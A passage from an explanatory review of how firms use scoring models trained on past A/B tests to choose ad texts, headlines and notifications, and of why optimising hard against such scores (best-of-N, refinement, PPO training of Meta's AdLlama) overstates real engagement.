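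Even cruder shortcuts can work for sorting. Jung and An trained a model to tell short videos in the top quarter for likes per view from those in the bottom quarter, using the title, category and a description of four frames. It was right 79.1% of the time, but a simple formula that used only the video's length was right 68.6% of the time.

Vidmob's result may still help Kroger decide what kinds of ads to make, and testing on a later period is a strength of the study. But the result offers little guidance for choosing between five versions of the same ad. According to Rijo, Kroger plans a live head-to-head test of the study's recommendations.

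## Choosing what to launch or test from the scores

A firm can launch the text with the highest score, use the scores to choose which texts to test live, or use the predicted click rates as starting estimates in a live test. Launching directly from the scores relies entirely on the model, whereas a live test can correct the model's mistakes. The right choice depends largely on how much traffic the firm can spare for testing.

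### Launching the highest-scored text

Nextdoor can't run a live test for every post. Each post goes out in about 600 emails, so a test of five subject lines would give each line 120 emails and, at a 5% click rate, about six clicks. The emails would run out before the test could show which line was best.

Zeng and colleagues therefore let the reward model decide. They compared three systems with the old rule of using the post's opening words, and measured the change in sessions, or visits to Nextdoor:

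| System | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the subject line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT copies the most interesting phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| The reward model chooses between that phrase and the opening words | +1% |

With the third system, weekly active users also rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

The better prompt told ChatGPT to copy a phrase of about ten words from the post, word for word, and to use the post's opening if nothing else stood out. The resulting lines did better than those ChatGPT wrote freely, but they still did worse than the old rule until the reward model could reject them.

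By the earlier estimate, the reward model chose ChatGPT's subject line in only about 225 of every 1,000 test pairs. If live posts were similar, most kept their old subject line, and the 1% gain came from a minority, such as posts that open with a greeting or a web address.

The last two rows of the table are good evidence for the reward model, because both systems used the same generator. But Zeng and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also didn't try a simple rule that replaces only greetings and links, which might have achieved much of the gain.

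An online shopping platform had a similar experience with product titles. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the first generated titles had a click-through rate 0.46% below that of human-written ones. After the platform trained the generator itself on click results, the generated titles had a rate 1.11% above that of the human-written ones.

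### More candidates, higher scores

Zeng and colleagues also tried best-of-N with up to five ChatGPT lines per post. Compared with a single line, the chosen line's average score was 1.18 times as high with two candidates, 1.29 with three, 1.36 with four and 1.42 with five. But in the live test, the extra candidates did not clearly improve on "best-of-2", which appears to be the existing choice between one ChatGPT line and the opening words.

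The engineers suspect a problem with caching. Nextdoor normally stores ChatGPT's lines and shares them between the groups in an experiment, but it hadn't set this up for the best-of-N test. Different groups could therefore get different ChatGPT lines for the same post, and the added noise may have hidden a gain.

The reward model may also have been unable to distinguish between ChatGPT's lines, since none of its training pairs contained two of them. The published description suggests that every candidate in this test came from ChatGPT. If so, the post's opening words, usually the safest choice, were no longer available.

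The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score even when the scores are meaningless, so the 42% rise is not evidence against these explanations. If scores follow a normal distribution, an 18% rise with two candidates implies rises of about 27%, 33% and 37% with three, four and five. Nextdoor's scores rose by 29%, 36% and 42%, much like what repeated random draws would produce.

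A rough formula shows how much of a higher score should reach real users. Suppose that the scores and the true click rates of the candidates are both normally distributed. Then

expected gain in click rate = ρ × e_N × S

Here S is the standard deviation of the candidates' true click rates, as a percentage of their average, and ρ is the correlation between score and true rate. The term e_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.16 for five.

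A model that picks the better of two texts 60% of the time has a ρ of about 0.31. If S is 10%, best-of-5 raises the click rate by 0.31 × 1.16 × 10%, or 3.6%, while a perfect model would raise it by 11.6%. With the 60% model, going from two candidates to five adds less than two percentage points to the increase. Sessions depend on much more than one email's subject line, so an effect of that size would be very hard to detect in Nextdoor's main metric.

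### A larger gain at Kuaishou

*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses push notifications at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A generator writes several notifications for a video in set styles, such as suspenseful or practical. A pairwise comparator, trained on small A/B tests, then compares them with the notification that an older, much larger language model wrote.

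In live tests, new text replaced the old in 85.2% of sends, and the click-through rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08%. Across all public-video notifications, including those written by people, the click-through rate rose by 4.026%. Daily active users rose by only 0.067%, so a large gain in clicks on one kind of message can mean a very small gain for the whole service.

These results don't show how much the comparator contributed, because Kuaishou changed the generator and the selection method together. The comparator's rankings suggest that the generator mattered a lot. After Bie and colleagues trained the generator on past notifications that had performed well, the comparator ranked its best candidate above the old text for 83% of videos, up from 44%.

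Kuaishou also tested the comparator on a measure that suits this use better than pair accuracy. Each video had live results for an old and a new notification, so Kuaishou could add up the clicks gained wherever the comparator preferred the new one. Perfect choices would have gained 14,463 clicks. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal notifications barely changes this total, but pair accuracy counts that mistake as much as one that loses many clicks. Kuaishou chose the smaller of two comparators, which gained more clicks despite slightly lower pair accuracy (73.58% against 73.77%).

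### Using the scores to build a slate

A promotional email to millions of people leaves plenty of traffic for testing, so the model doesn't have to find the winner. It only has to help put some strong texts into the slate. Lee and colleagues built their system at Meta on this principle. It produces candidates as follows:

1. A language model receives a human-written text and writes five alternatives.
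2. The scoring model ranks them.
3. The language model receives the ranked list and writes a critique of what seems to make the top texts better than the bottom ones.
4. Using the critique and the current favourite, it writes five more.
5. The scoring model ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer.

The system runs this loop many times in parallel to fill a slate. The generator never changes, since the scores affect it only through its prompt. Lee and colleagues use only one round of refinement, because an independent model gave lower scores to texts from later rounds.

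The live test then uses Thompson sampling, a kind of bandit algorithm that gives each text traffic in proportion to the probability that it is the best. The test divides the first batch of emails equally. Suppose two subject lines each go to 1,000 people and get 30 and 20 clicks. If every click rate was equally plausible beforehand, the first line now has about a 92% chance of being better, so it gets about 92% of the next batch. The second line still gets some emails, so it can recover if its low click count was due to chance.

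The largest experiment tested 10 human-written texts and 40 AI-written ones on 5.1 million recipients, in three batches. The best AI text had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human text. AI wrote all of the top six texts and 13 of the top 15.

Launching the text the scoring model ranked first would have been a bad mistake. It finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human-written text, and the model had ranked the text that did best only 19th.

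Recall at k is a fairer measure for this use. It is the share of the true top performers found among the k highest-scored candidates:

recall at k = (top performers among the k highest-scored) / (all top performers)

Taking the six texts that beat every human text as the top performers gives these results:

| Highest-scored texts kept | Top performers among them | Recall | Average recall of a random choice |
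|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 15 | 2 | 33% | 30% |
| 20 | 4 | 67% | 40% |
| 25 | 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 5 | 83% | 60% |

A firm that tested only the top 10 would have missed all six, and one that tested the top 30 would have missed one. Lee and colleagues conclude that firms should test many candidates and judge a scoring model by its recall instead of its top-ranked candidate.

They also simulated how many opens a firm would lose while testing a wide slate, treating the open rates from the experiment as exact. The slate held the 10 human texts and the 30 highest-scored AI texts, and the test covered 100,000 emails. Equal allocation and Thompson sampling both ended with a text that beat the best human one in essentially every run. During the test, equal allocation's open rate was below the best text's by 44% of an average human text's open rate, and Thompson sampling's was below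 it by 16%. With only the 10 highest-scored AI texts in the slate, neither method could beat the best human text, however many emails the firm sent.

### How much the scoring model contributed

A recall of 83% sounds impressive, but keeping 30 texts out of 50 is not very selective. The chance that 30 texts picked at random would include at least five of the six is

[C(30,5) × C(20,1) + C(30,6)] / C(50,6) = 3,443,895 / 15,890,700 ≈ 22%

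where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The evidence is a little stronger with a looser definition of success. Of the 22 texts that beat the average human one, 16 were in the model's top 30, and a random choice would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

The model's errors also follow an odd pattern:

| Position in the model's ranking | Texts that beat the average human text | Texts that beat every human text |
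|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 11–30 | 13 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 31–50 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

A useful ranking should have the most successes at the top. Here the ten highest-scored texts did no better than the bottom twenty, and almost all of the model's recall comes from the middle twenty. With only 50 texts this could be chance, since a random ranking would also put none of the six best in the top ten 24% of the time. But the result gives a firm little reason to expect a cut-off of 30 to work as well in its next campaign.

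This was a hard test for the scoring model because each AI text in the slate had already scored highest among the ten from its run. The model could have been good at filtering out weak candidates even if it couldn't rank the remaining ones well. Meta would have needed to test some of the discarded texts to find out whether the filtering worked.

The success of the AI texts as a group could also be due to chance. If authorship made no difference, the six best of the 50 texts would all come from the 40 AI ones with probability C(40,6)/C(50,6), or 24%. The true figure is probably higher, because several AI texts may be variations on the same good idea and so tend to finish close together.

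The size of the lead is harder to attribute to the number of attempts or to noise. With 40 attempts against 10, the AI texts had a better chance of producing an exceptional one, but only modestly so. If all 50 came from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the best of 40 would typically beat the best of 10 by about 10%. Noise can't account for much of the rest. If the three batches were the same size, each text went to about 34,000 people in the first batch. At an open rate of 10%, the standard error would then be only 1.6% of that rate.

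Two smaller experiments had similar results:

| Experiment | AI texts | Human texts | Recipients | Lead of the best AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 40 | 10 | 5.1 million | 45.1% |
| Push notification | 10 | 3 | 2.7 million | 46.7% |
| Second promotional email | 25 | 7 | 2.1 million | 36.2% |

Three large leads are convincing evidence that the whole process produces better texts than Meta's usual one. They don't show that the scoring model is responsible, because none of the experiments included AI texts made without it. A capable language model asked for forty alternatives might have produced a winner without the scores, and the human reviewers may have removed some bad texts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that generation, scoring, filtering and review all shaped the slate.

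Meta could make the missing comparison with little extra work. It could run the same prompts with the ranked list shuffled, pick one text at random from each run, and add ten of these texts to the next slate. If they did as well as the others, the scoring model would be unnecessary.

### Two ways to check a shortlist

*Creative4U* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese shopping site Taobao has run to choose ten advertising images from as many as 100 generated ones. The model first compares each candidate with the product's current image, which usually leaves about 12% of the candidates, and then compares every remaining pair. For 100 candidates, this takes about 166 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair from the start would take 4,950.

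For a month at a time, Taobao filled the ten places using the model, a bandit or random choice, and left the rest of its advertising system unchanged. The table shows the gain in click-through rate over random choice:

| What happens to the ten images | Bandit | Creative4U |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao shows them without further ranking | +4.67% | +7.07% |
| Taobao's live ranking system chooses among them | +2.43% | +3.75% |

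This comparison is better evidence that selection helps than any of Meta's experiments, because only the selection method changed. The model's advantage over random choice was about half as large when a live system made the final choice, presumably because that system avoids many of the same weak images. A scoring model that feeds a bandit may likewise add less than its accuracy suggests. However, *Creative4U* gives no confidence intervals, and its model was trained on human annotators' judgments, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on A/B tests would do.

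To check what its shortlist leaves out, a firm can also test some candidates from outside it, as *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) recommends. Suppose a firm scores 200 texts and tests the top 30, plus 10 picked at random from the other 170. If one of those 10 beats the current text, the firm can estimate that about 16 of the 160 untested texts would also beat it. This estimate is very rough, but it improves as the firm repeats the exercise over many campaigns.

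The paper's results look excellent. On 318 past tests of web pages, the model favoured the new version in 126, and these included 118 of the 137 new versions that had won, a recall of 86%. But the researchers work for Squoosh, which developed the model, and they can't disclose where the tests came from. They also don't know how far the sites overlap with the model's training data. The paper's advice is therefore more useful than its recall figure.

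### Predicted click rates as a starting point

A news publisher often has enough readers to test its headlines a little, but not enough to test them thoroughly before the story goes stale. An ordinary bandit wastes some of this traffic because it starts with no information about which headline is best. Ye and colleagues' method, LOLA, gives the bandit an initial estimate.

LOLA treats the model's prediction as if it came from an earlier test. If the model predicts a click-through rate of 1%, for example, the bandit begins as though it had already shown the headline 1,000 times and received 10 clicks. Real data then dilute this imaginary sample. If the headline gets 10 clicks from its first 500 real impressions, a rate of 2%, the combined estimate is

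(10 + 10) / (1,000 + 500) = 1.33%

If the model's prediction is entered as 10 clicks in 1,000 imaginary impressions, the estimated click rate after 5,000 real impressions and 100 real clicks is 110/6,000, or 1.83%. The size of the imaginary sample determines how much weight the prediction has in the bandit. A sample of zero gives an ordinary bandit, while real clicks barely change the estimate if the sample is very large.

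Ye and colleagues use this idea in an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always shows the headline with the highest plausible click rate. The plausible rate, or bound, is the observed rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

bound = clicks / n + α × √(ln t / n)

Here n is the number of impressions this headline has had, t is the total across all headlines, and α sets the size of the bonus. A headline with few impressions gets a large bonus, so the algorithm tries it even if its early results are mediocre.

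LOLA calculates one bound from real clicks alone and another that includes the imaginary sample, then uses the lower of the two. Take a headline that has had 200 of a test's first 800 impressions, with an α of 0.08, the value that Ye and colleagues chose:

| | Model too optimistic | Model too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click rate | 3% | 1% |
| Clicks in 200 real impressions | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
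| Bound from real clicks alone | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Bound with the imaginary sample | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Bound that LOLA uses | 2.5% | 1.8% |

When the model overrates a headline, real clicks quickly correct the error, but a headline it underrates continues to get fewer impressions because of the low prediction. Ye and colleagues accept this asymmetry because a test has several weak headlines that the model could overrate and only one best headline that it could underrate. Still, an unusual headline that the model wrongly scores low might get too few impressions for its clicks to correct the error.

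The rule matters less than the imaginary sample. In very short tests, LOLA got 0.74% fewer clicks than a version that used only the bound with the imaginary sample, and in the longest tests it got 0.47% more.

### LOLA's gains in short and long tests

Ye and colleagues evaluated LOLA by simulation on Upworthy tests held out from training. They took each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate and generated random clicks from it. The predictions came from their fine-tuned Llama model, which picked the best headline in 46.9% of tests. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than three alternatives. The A/B test in the last column splits a fifth of the traffic equally among the headlines and then shows only the leader.

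| Impressions per headline | Against an ordinary bandit | Against launching the model's favourite | Against an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +6.95% | +0.09% | +8.69% |
| 200 | +4.98% | +1.78% | +8.16% |
| 400 | +3.96% | +3.02% | +5.76% |
| 1,000 | +2.23% | +5.02% | +5.08% |

With 50 impressions per headline, LOLA does no better than launching the model's top-ranked headline, because a headline with a 1.5% click rate would get less than one click on average, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. With 1,000 impressions per headline, LOLA gains 5.02% over the model's top-ranked headline, but its lead over the ordinary bandit shrinks to 2.23%. That lead would probably be even smaller with Upworthy's real traffic, where the average variant got 3,569 impressions during the test alone.

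Launching the headline the model scores highest works better than running an ordinary bandit until traffic reaches about 500 impressions per headline, after which the bandit works better. LOLA matches or beats both throughout, so the firm doesn't need to know in advance how much traffic it will have.

A firm that already uses Thompson sampling can add an imaginary sample to that algorithm instead, though the UCB version got more clicks in these simulations. The gains were also modest when the aim was to identify a good headline as quickly as possible. A version of LOLA designed for this aim succeeded 2.4 percentage points more often than an equal-split A/B test and used 1.5% fewer impressions.

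The simulation could understate the value of the predictions. Each recorded click rate includes some luck, which the simulation treats as a lasting property of the headline. A bandit can learn this luck from the simulated clicks, but no model could predict it from the headline's words.

Ye and colleagues chose the size of the imaginary sample by trying several values on separate data. A sample of 1,000 worked best, and 1,800 did nearly as well. This gives a rough sense of what the model is worth. For a headline with a 1.5% click rate, a real test of 1,000 impressions has a standard error of

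√(0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000) ≈ 0.38 percentage points

so the bandit does best when it treats the prediction as about that accurate. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 10% lift takes about 108,000 impressions per headline. A model worth 1,000 of them is a real help to a publisher that can spare only a few hundred, but it hardly reduces the traffic needed to separate two good headlines.

LOLA needs predicted click rates, so a firm that trained its model only on which versions won or lost would first have to convert the model's scores to click rates, as described earlier.

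### A live test on web comics

NAVER WEBTOON, a South Korean web-comics company, has tried a similar method on real users. It uses readers' comments to interest other readers in a new comic, and chooses which comments to show with a Thompson-sampling bandit. In *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, Lee and Kang (2026) had GPT-4.1 estimate each comment's click rate from its text, then gave that estimate the same weight as data from 40 impressions. One version adjusted the estimates for how men and women might react to the comment. Another raised the estimates for comments that expressed what was distinctive about the comic.

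About 595,000 users saw each version for four weeks, and a third group of the same size had a bandit with no predictions. The gender-adjusted version raised the click-through rate by 1.48%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.48% to 3.55%, so it may have had no effect. The version that favoured distinctive comments lowered the rate by 5.68%, a statistically significant loss.

The results look better for comments that had received little traffic. Among those with 10 to 49 earlier impressions, the click-through rate was 9.51% higher with the gender-adjusted predictions and 7.76% higher with the other predictions. Above 200 impressions, it was 3.07% higher with the gender-adjusted predictions but 4.16% lower with the others. This fits Ye and colleagues' simulations, where predictions help most at the start.

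These comparisons are less reliable than the overall ones because the predictions influenced which comments reached each level of traffic. For the gender-adjusted version, the overall gain is smaller than the gain in every group with at least 10 earlier impressions. The predictions may have moved traffic towards comments at a stage when they get fewer clicks.

Badly scaled predictions may explain part of the disappointing result. GPT-4.1 was prompted to give typical comments a click rate of 10% to 30%, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. A comment rated at 20% started with eight imaginary clicks, which would normally take about 440 real impressions to get. The median comment got 12 impressions a week, and the bandit used only the last seven days of clicks, so the inflated predictions kept the estimated click rates of most comments too high.

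Lee and Kang chose 40 imaginary impressions to make the effect of the predictions visible, not to get the most clicks. Ye and colleagues instead trained their model on real click rates and used past tests to choose how much weight to give its predictions. A firm with its own archive of experiments can do the same before it exposes any users to the result.

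## Why scores overstate engagement under stronger optimisation

If a firm scores fifty subject lines and sends the one with the highest score, that line will usually do worse than predicted. This happens even when the scores are right on average, because the top line probably got there partly through an error that raised its score. If the firm searches through thousands of candidates, or trains its generator to raise the score, the score can keep rising while the real click rate levels off or falls.

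### The top score usually includes a lucky error

Smith and Winkler proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimated value should, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three subject lines are equally good and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 points on average.

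The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, put it at 0.54 points when neighbouring options are one point apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. Machine-written rewordings of one sentence tend to be about equally good, so a firm choosing among them will probably see disappointment near the high end of this range.

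A simple model shows how much of a high score is real. Let

s = v + e

where s is a text's score, v is its true appeal and e is the error. Suppose that v and e are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, and that ρ is the correlation between s and v. Then a text with score s has an expected true appeal of ρ² × s.

Pair accuracy gives an estimate of ρ. For two randomly chosen texts, the gap in score and the gap in appeal also have correlation ρ, and the chance that both gaps point the same way is

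pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Meta's scorer for AdLlama had a pair accuracy of about 57%, which gives a ρ of 0.22 and a ρ² of about 0.05. On this model's scale, a text that scores ten points above average is only about half a point better than average.

The table shows the gain from best-of-N in standard deviations of true appeal, calculated with the earlier formula. The last column uses the earlier estimate of the scorer's true accuracy after allowing for noisy labels.

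| Candidates | Perfect score | Scorer right on 57% of pairs | Scorer right on 67.5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 | 1.69 |

If the candidates' true click rates have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, selecting with the 57% scorer raises the click rate by 2.5% with five candidates and 4.9% with fifty. Ten times as many candidates therefore only about doubles the gain. In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected appeal, so choosing from more candidates never lowers the expected click rate.

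Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average before acting on it, which here means multiplying every score by ρ². This corrects the overstated forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the firm knows that some scores are less reliable than others, it can shrink those more, which can change the ranking. Suppose a conventional line scores 2 and a very unusual one scores 3. If half of the first score and a quarter of the second are likely to be real, the adjusted scores are 1 and 0.75, so the conventional line ranks first.

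### Measuring how far selection moves the generator

Researchers usually measure the strength of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares how often each text appears after optimisation, P(y), with how often the original generator writes it, Q(y):

KL = Σ P(y) × log[P(y)/Q(y)]

It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-N, it has a simple formula with natural logarithms:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

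To derive it, rank everything the generator might write by score, and let u be the share of its output that ranks below a given text. For a single draft, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N drafts, it has density N × u^(N−1), so the divergence is

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) × log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.81 for best-of-5, 2.93 for best-of-50 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the score's quality, so choosing by a meaningless score moves the output as far as choosing by a perfect one.

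*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, which is lower when the generator repeats itself. If a generator can write only two lines, each half the time, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, even when the firm takes the best of fifty drafts.

### When more selection does harm

The reassuring result above assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent of the text. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error on an ordinary text. Under these assumptions, as the firm raises its score threshold, the average true appeal of the texts that pass falls back to that of an unselected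 draft, and the benefit of selection disappears.

A penalty on KL divergence may not prevent scores from overstating engagement. Suppose the generator writes a certain text once in 100 million drafts, and the text has an absurd score of one million. Training could raise its frequency to one in 10,000, which would add 100 to the average score at a divergence of less than 0.001. Nearly all of the generator's output would be the same as before.

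Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for chat answers and found no clear sign of them. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama model looked roughly normal, and a direct search for strings with extremely high scores found none high enough to exploit in this way. These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual reason why too much optimisation does harm, though they don't settle the question for models trained on clicks.

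The more likely reason is that the search reaches texts unlike any in the training data. If longer ads got more clicks in every past test, but none of those ads ran beyond 200 words, a scoring model may learn that longer is better and give its highest score to a 600-word ad. The error affects every very long ad, so it is no longer random.

Even a rare flaw of this kind can reverse the gain. In an invented example, one draft in 100 repeats its offer three times, which no text in the training data did. The model scores these drafts above all others, but their true appeal is one standard deviation below average. On all other drafts, the model is still 57% accurate.

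| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.15 |
| 50 | 39% | −0.10 |
| 200 | 87% | −0.79 |

The gain peaks at about ten candidates, and with fifty the firm would do better to pick a draft at random. But the flaw would hardly show in pair accuracy, which would fall by less than one percentage point on a test set of such drafts and not at all on human-written texts.

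### Experiments on over-optimisation

Studying over-optimisation requires measuring the true outcome at many levels of optimisation, and collecting enough human judgments for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of chatbot answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

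The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the gain peaked at best-of-50, for example, it would vanish at about best-of-340,000. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

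When they used reinforcement learning to train the generator, the formula was slightly different:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A divergence of 3 is therefore a much larger amount of optimisation for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, so a firm can't use a limit that is safe for one method as the limit for the other.

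Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two scores to random error, but they attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. More data and larger reward models both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

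Both papers use another model to measure the true outcome, which is a weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in one test by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A reward model chose among N attempts at each problem, and as N grew, the share of correct answers first rose and then fell.

Their theory explains why a good average accuracy offers limited protection. They measure a reward model's error on texts that the generator normally writes, but a large N finds texts that it rarely writes. Suppose the best possible line is one that the generator writes once in 100 drafts. Then there are cases in which every method of selection falls short of that line by at least

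¼ × √(100 × ε²) = 2.5 × ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error of the scores. For a line that appears once in 10,000 drafts, the figure is 25 × ε. A generator that often writes good lines therefore needs a less accurate scorer.

Huang and colleagues also propose a more cautious selection method, which limits how much more often any text can appear than it would without selection. This prevents a rare text with an extreme score from dominating the choices. With a limit of three in the invented example, the flawed drafts would make up at most 3% of the firm's choices, however many drafts it generated. Huang and colleagues prove that this method doesn't get worse as N grows.

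Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the best N instead. They argue that the true outcome changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. It fell throughout for some of their small reward models, which were trained on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong, and the best policy was to ignore those models.

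The theorem is stated for any true outcome, which seems too general. If the only good texts are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles by score and those in the top 0.1%, the chance that the highest-scoring candidate is good is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 7% with thirty and 99% with 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true appeal rises and then falls as the score increases, which is probably the usual case.

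Their HedgeTune algorithm uses a sample of texts with both scores and true outcomes to find the N at which the true outcome peaks. A firm would have to get those outcomes from live tests of generated texts, including some with very high scores. They also try a softer version of best-of-N, which picks each text with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so the top-scoring text isn't always chosen. In one simulation, the scores were wrong only for the top 5% of texts. The softer version with a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N when there were about fifty or more candidates.

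How much a firm can gain before the peak also depends on how much data it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the firm allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can't help, because the data contain too little information about which texts are best.

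They checked the dependence on M by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and testing best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates, again with a large model as the judge. The formula fitted well, and still fitted fairly well when they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, which is close to the error rate that small A/B tests can produce.

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. Meta's 7 million pairs are about 900 times as many as the 7,820 that Jung and An kept from Upworthy, but under this formula they would raise the highest achievable gain by only about a third. (The two datasets differ in much else, so this is only a rough guide.)

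### Repeated refinement at Meta

Lee and colleagues found signs of over-optimisation in their system for writing advertisements. In a separate offline study, they trained two scoring models on different sets of past experiments. They used one model to guide the generator for up to three rounds and the other only to grade the results. The table shows the average gain over the first drafts, in Bradley–Terry units.

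| Rounds of refinement | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the held-out model | Chance of beating a first draft, from the held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

After one round, the two models predict similar gains. After three rounds, the guiding model's predicted gain is still close to 0.3, while the held-out model's has fallen by more than half. The guiding model's scores alone would give little reason to prefer one round to two.

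The held-out model also ranked the typical text from the first round above 91% of the first drafts. This figure is much higher than the 59% chance of winning because the first drafts had very similar scores, so a small improvement was enough to pass most of them.

These results differ slightly from the classic pattern, in which the guiding score keeps rising. Here it barely changed in the second round and fell in the third. The generator may have stopped finding improvements, and perhaps it wrote stranger text each time it was prompted to push further. But the widening gap between the two models' scores suggests that some of the later changes scored well only with the guiding model.

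The held-out judge is also a model, so it can expose errors that the guiding model picked up from its own set of experiments, but not errors that both models share. If past readers often clicked on clickbait, for instance, both models will have learned to score it highly. If neither was trained on texts that repeat their offer three times, both may overrate such texts. The true gain after one round could therefore be smaller than 0.355, and the true peak could come earlier. The live experiments stopped at one round, so there are no live data on how readers would have responded to later rounds.

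### How Meta trained AdLlama

AdLlama's training changed the generator itself, unlike best-of-N and refinement. Jiang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already trained to imitate curated ads, some written by a larger language model and some by contractors. They then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model rewrites an advertiser's text, the scoring model scores the rewrite, and PPO makes rewrites that score better than expected slightly more likely. The training used about 5.5 million human-written ad texts.

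The quantity that PPO tried to raise was the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text, y is the rewording and r is the score. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, and length(y) counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. The weights β and α set the strength of each penalty.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.1 and the new model has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain line. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the line's score falls by about 0.23. The change is worthwhile only if the line originally scored at least that much higher than the alternatives.

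Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. This was a sensible fix for a visible fault, but it does nothing about faults nobody has noticed. The KL penalty is more general, though in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it only acted like stopping training earlier. For any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty.

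PPO reliably raised the score, but even with both penalties, Jiang and colleagues began to see "irrelevant or repetitive text" after a certain number of training steps. They attribute this to over-optimisation. Advertisers rarely submit repetitive text, so the scoring model's training data probably contained few examples of it.

They dealt with the problem by choosing which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to release. They used a second scoring model, trained on a different part of the data, to track text quality during training, and had people compare a small sample of outputs. The second model had the same limitation as the held-out judge in the refinement study. The human check was still valuable, because people can recognise irrelevant or repetitive text without knowing anything about click rates.

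### AdLlama's live result

In a ten-week randomised test on 34,849 advertisers, Meta compared AdLlama, the chosen checkpoint, with the imitation model it was trained from. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, at roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1% (p = 0.03). The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, the rate calculated from total clicks and impressions was 13% higher.

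The test measured the effect of the tool as advertisers used it, not of the text alone. Advertisers saw the suggestions, picked the ones they liked and could edit them, so they would presumably have rejected any irrelevant or repetitive text that remained. The result also covers every ad of the relevant type that they created during the test, including ads with no generated text, so the gain on the generated ads alone may have been larger.

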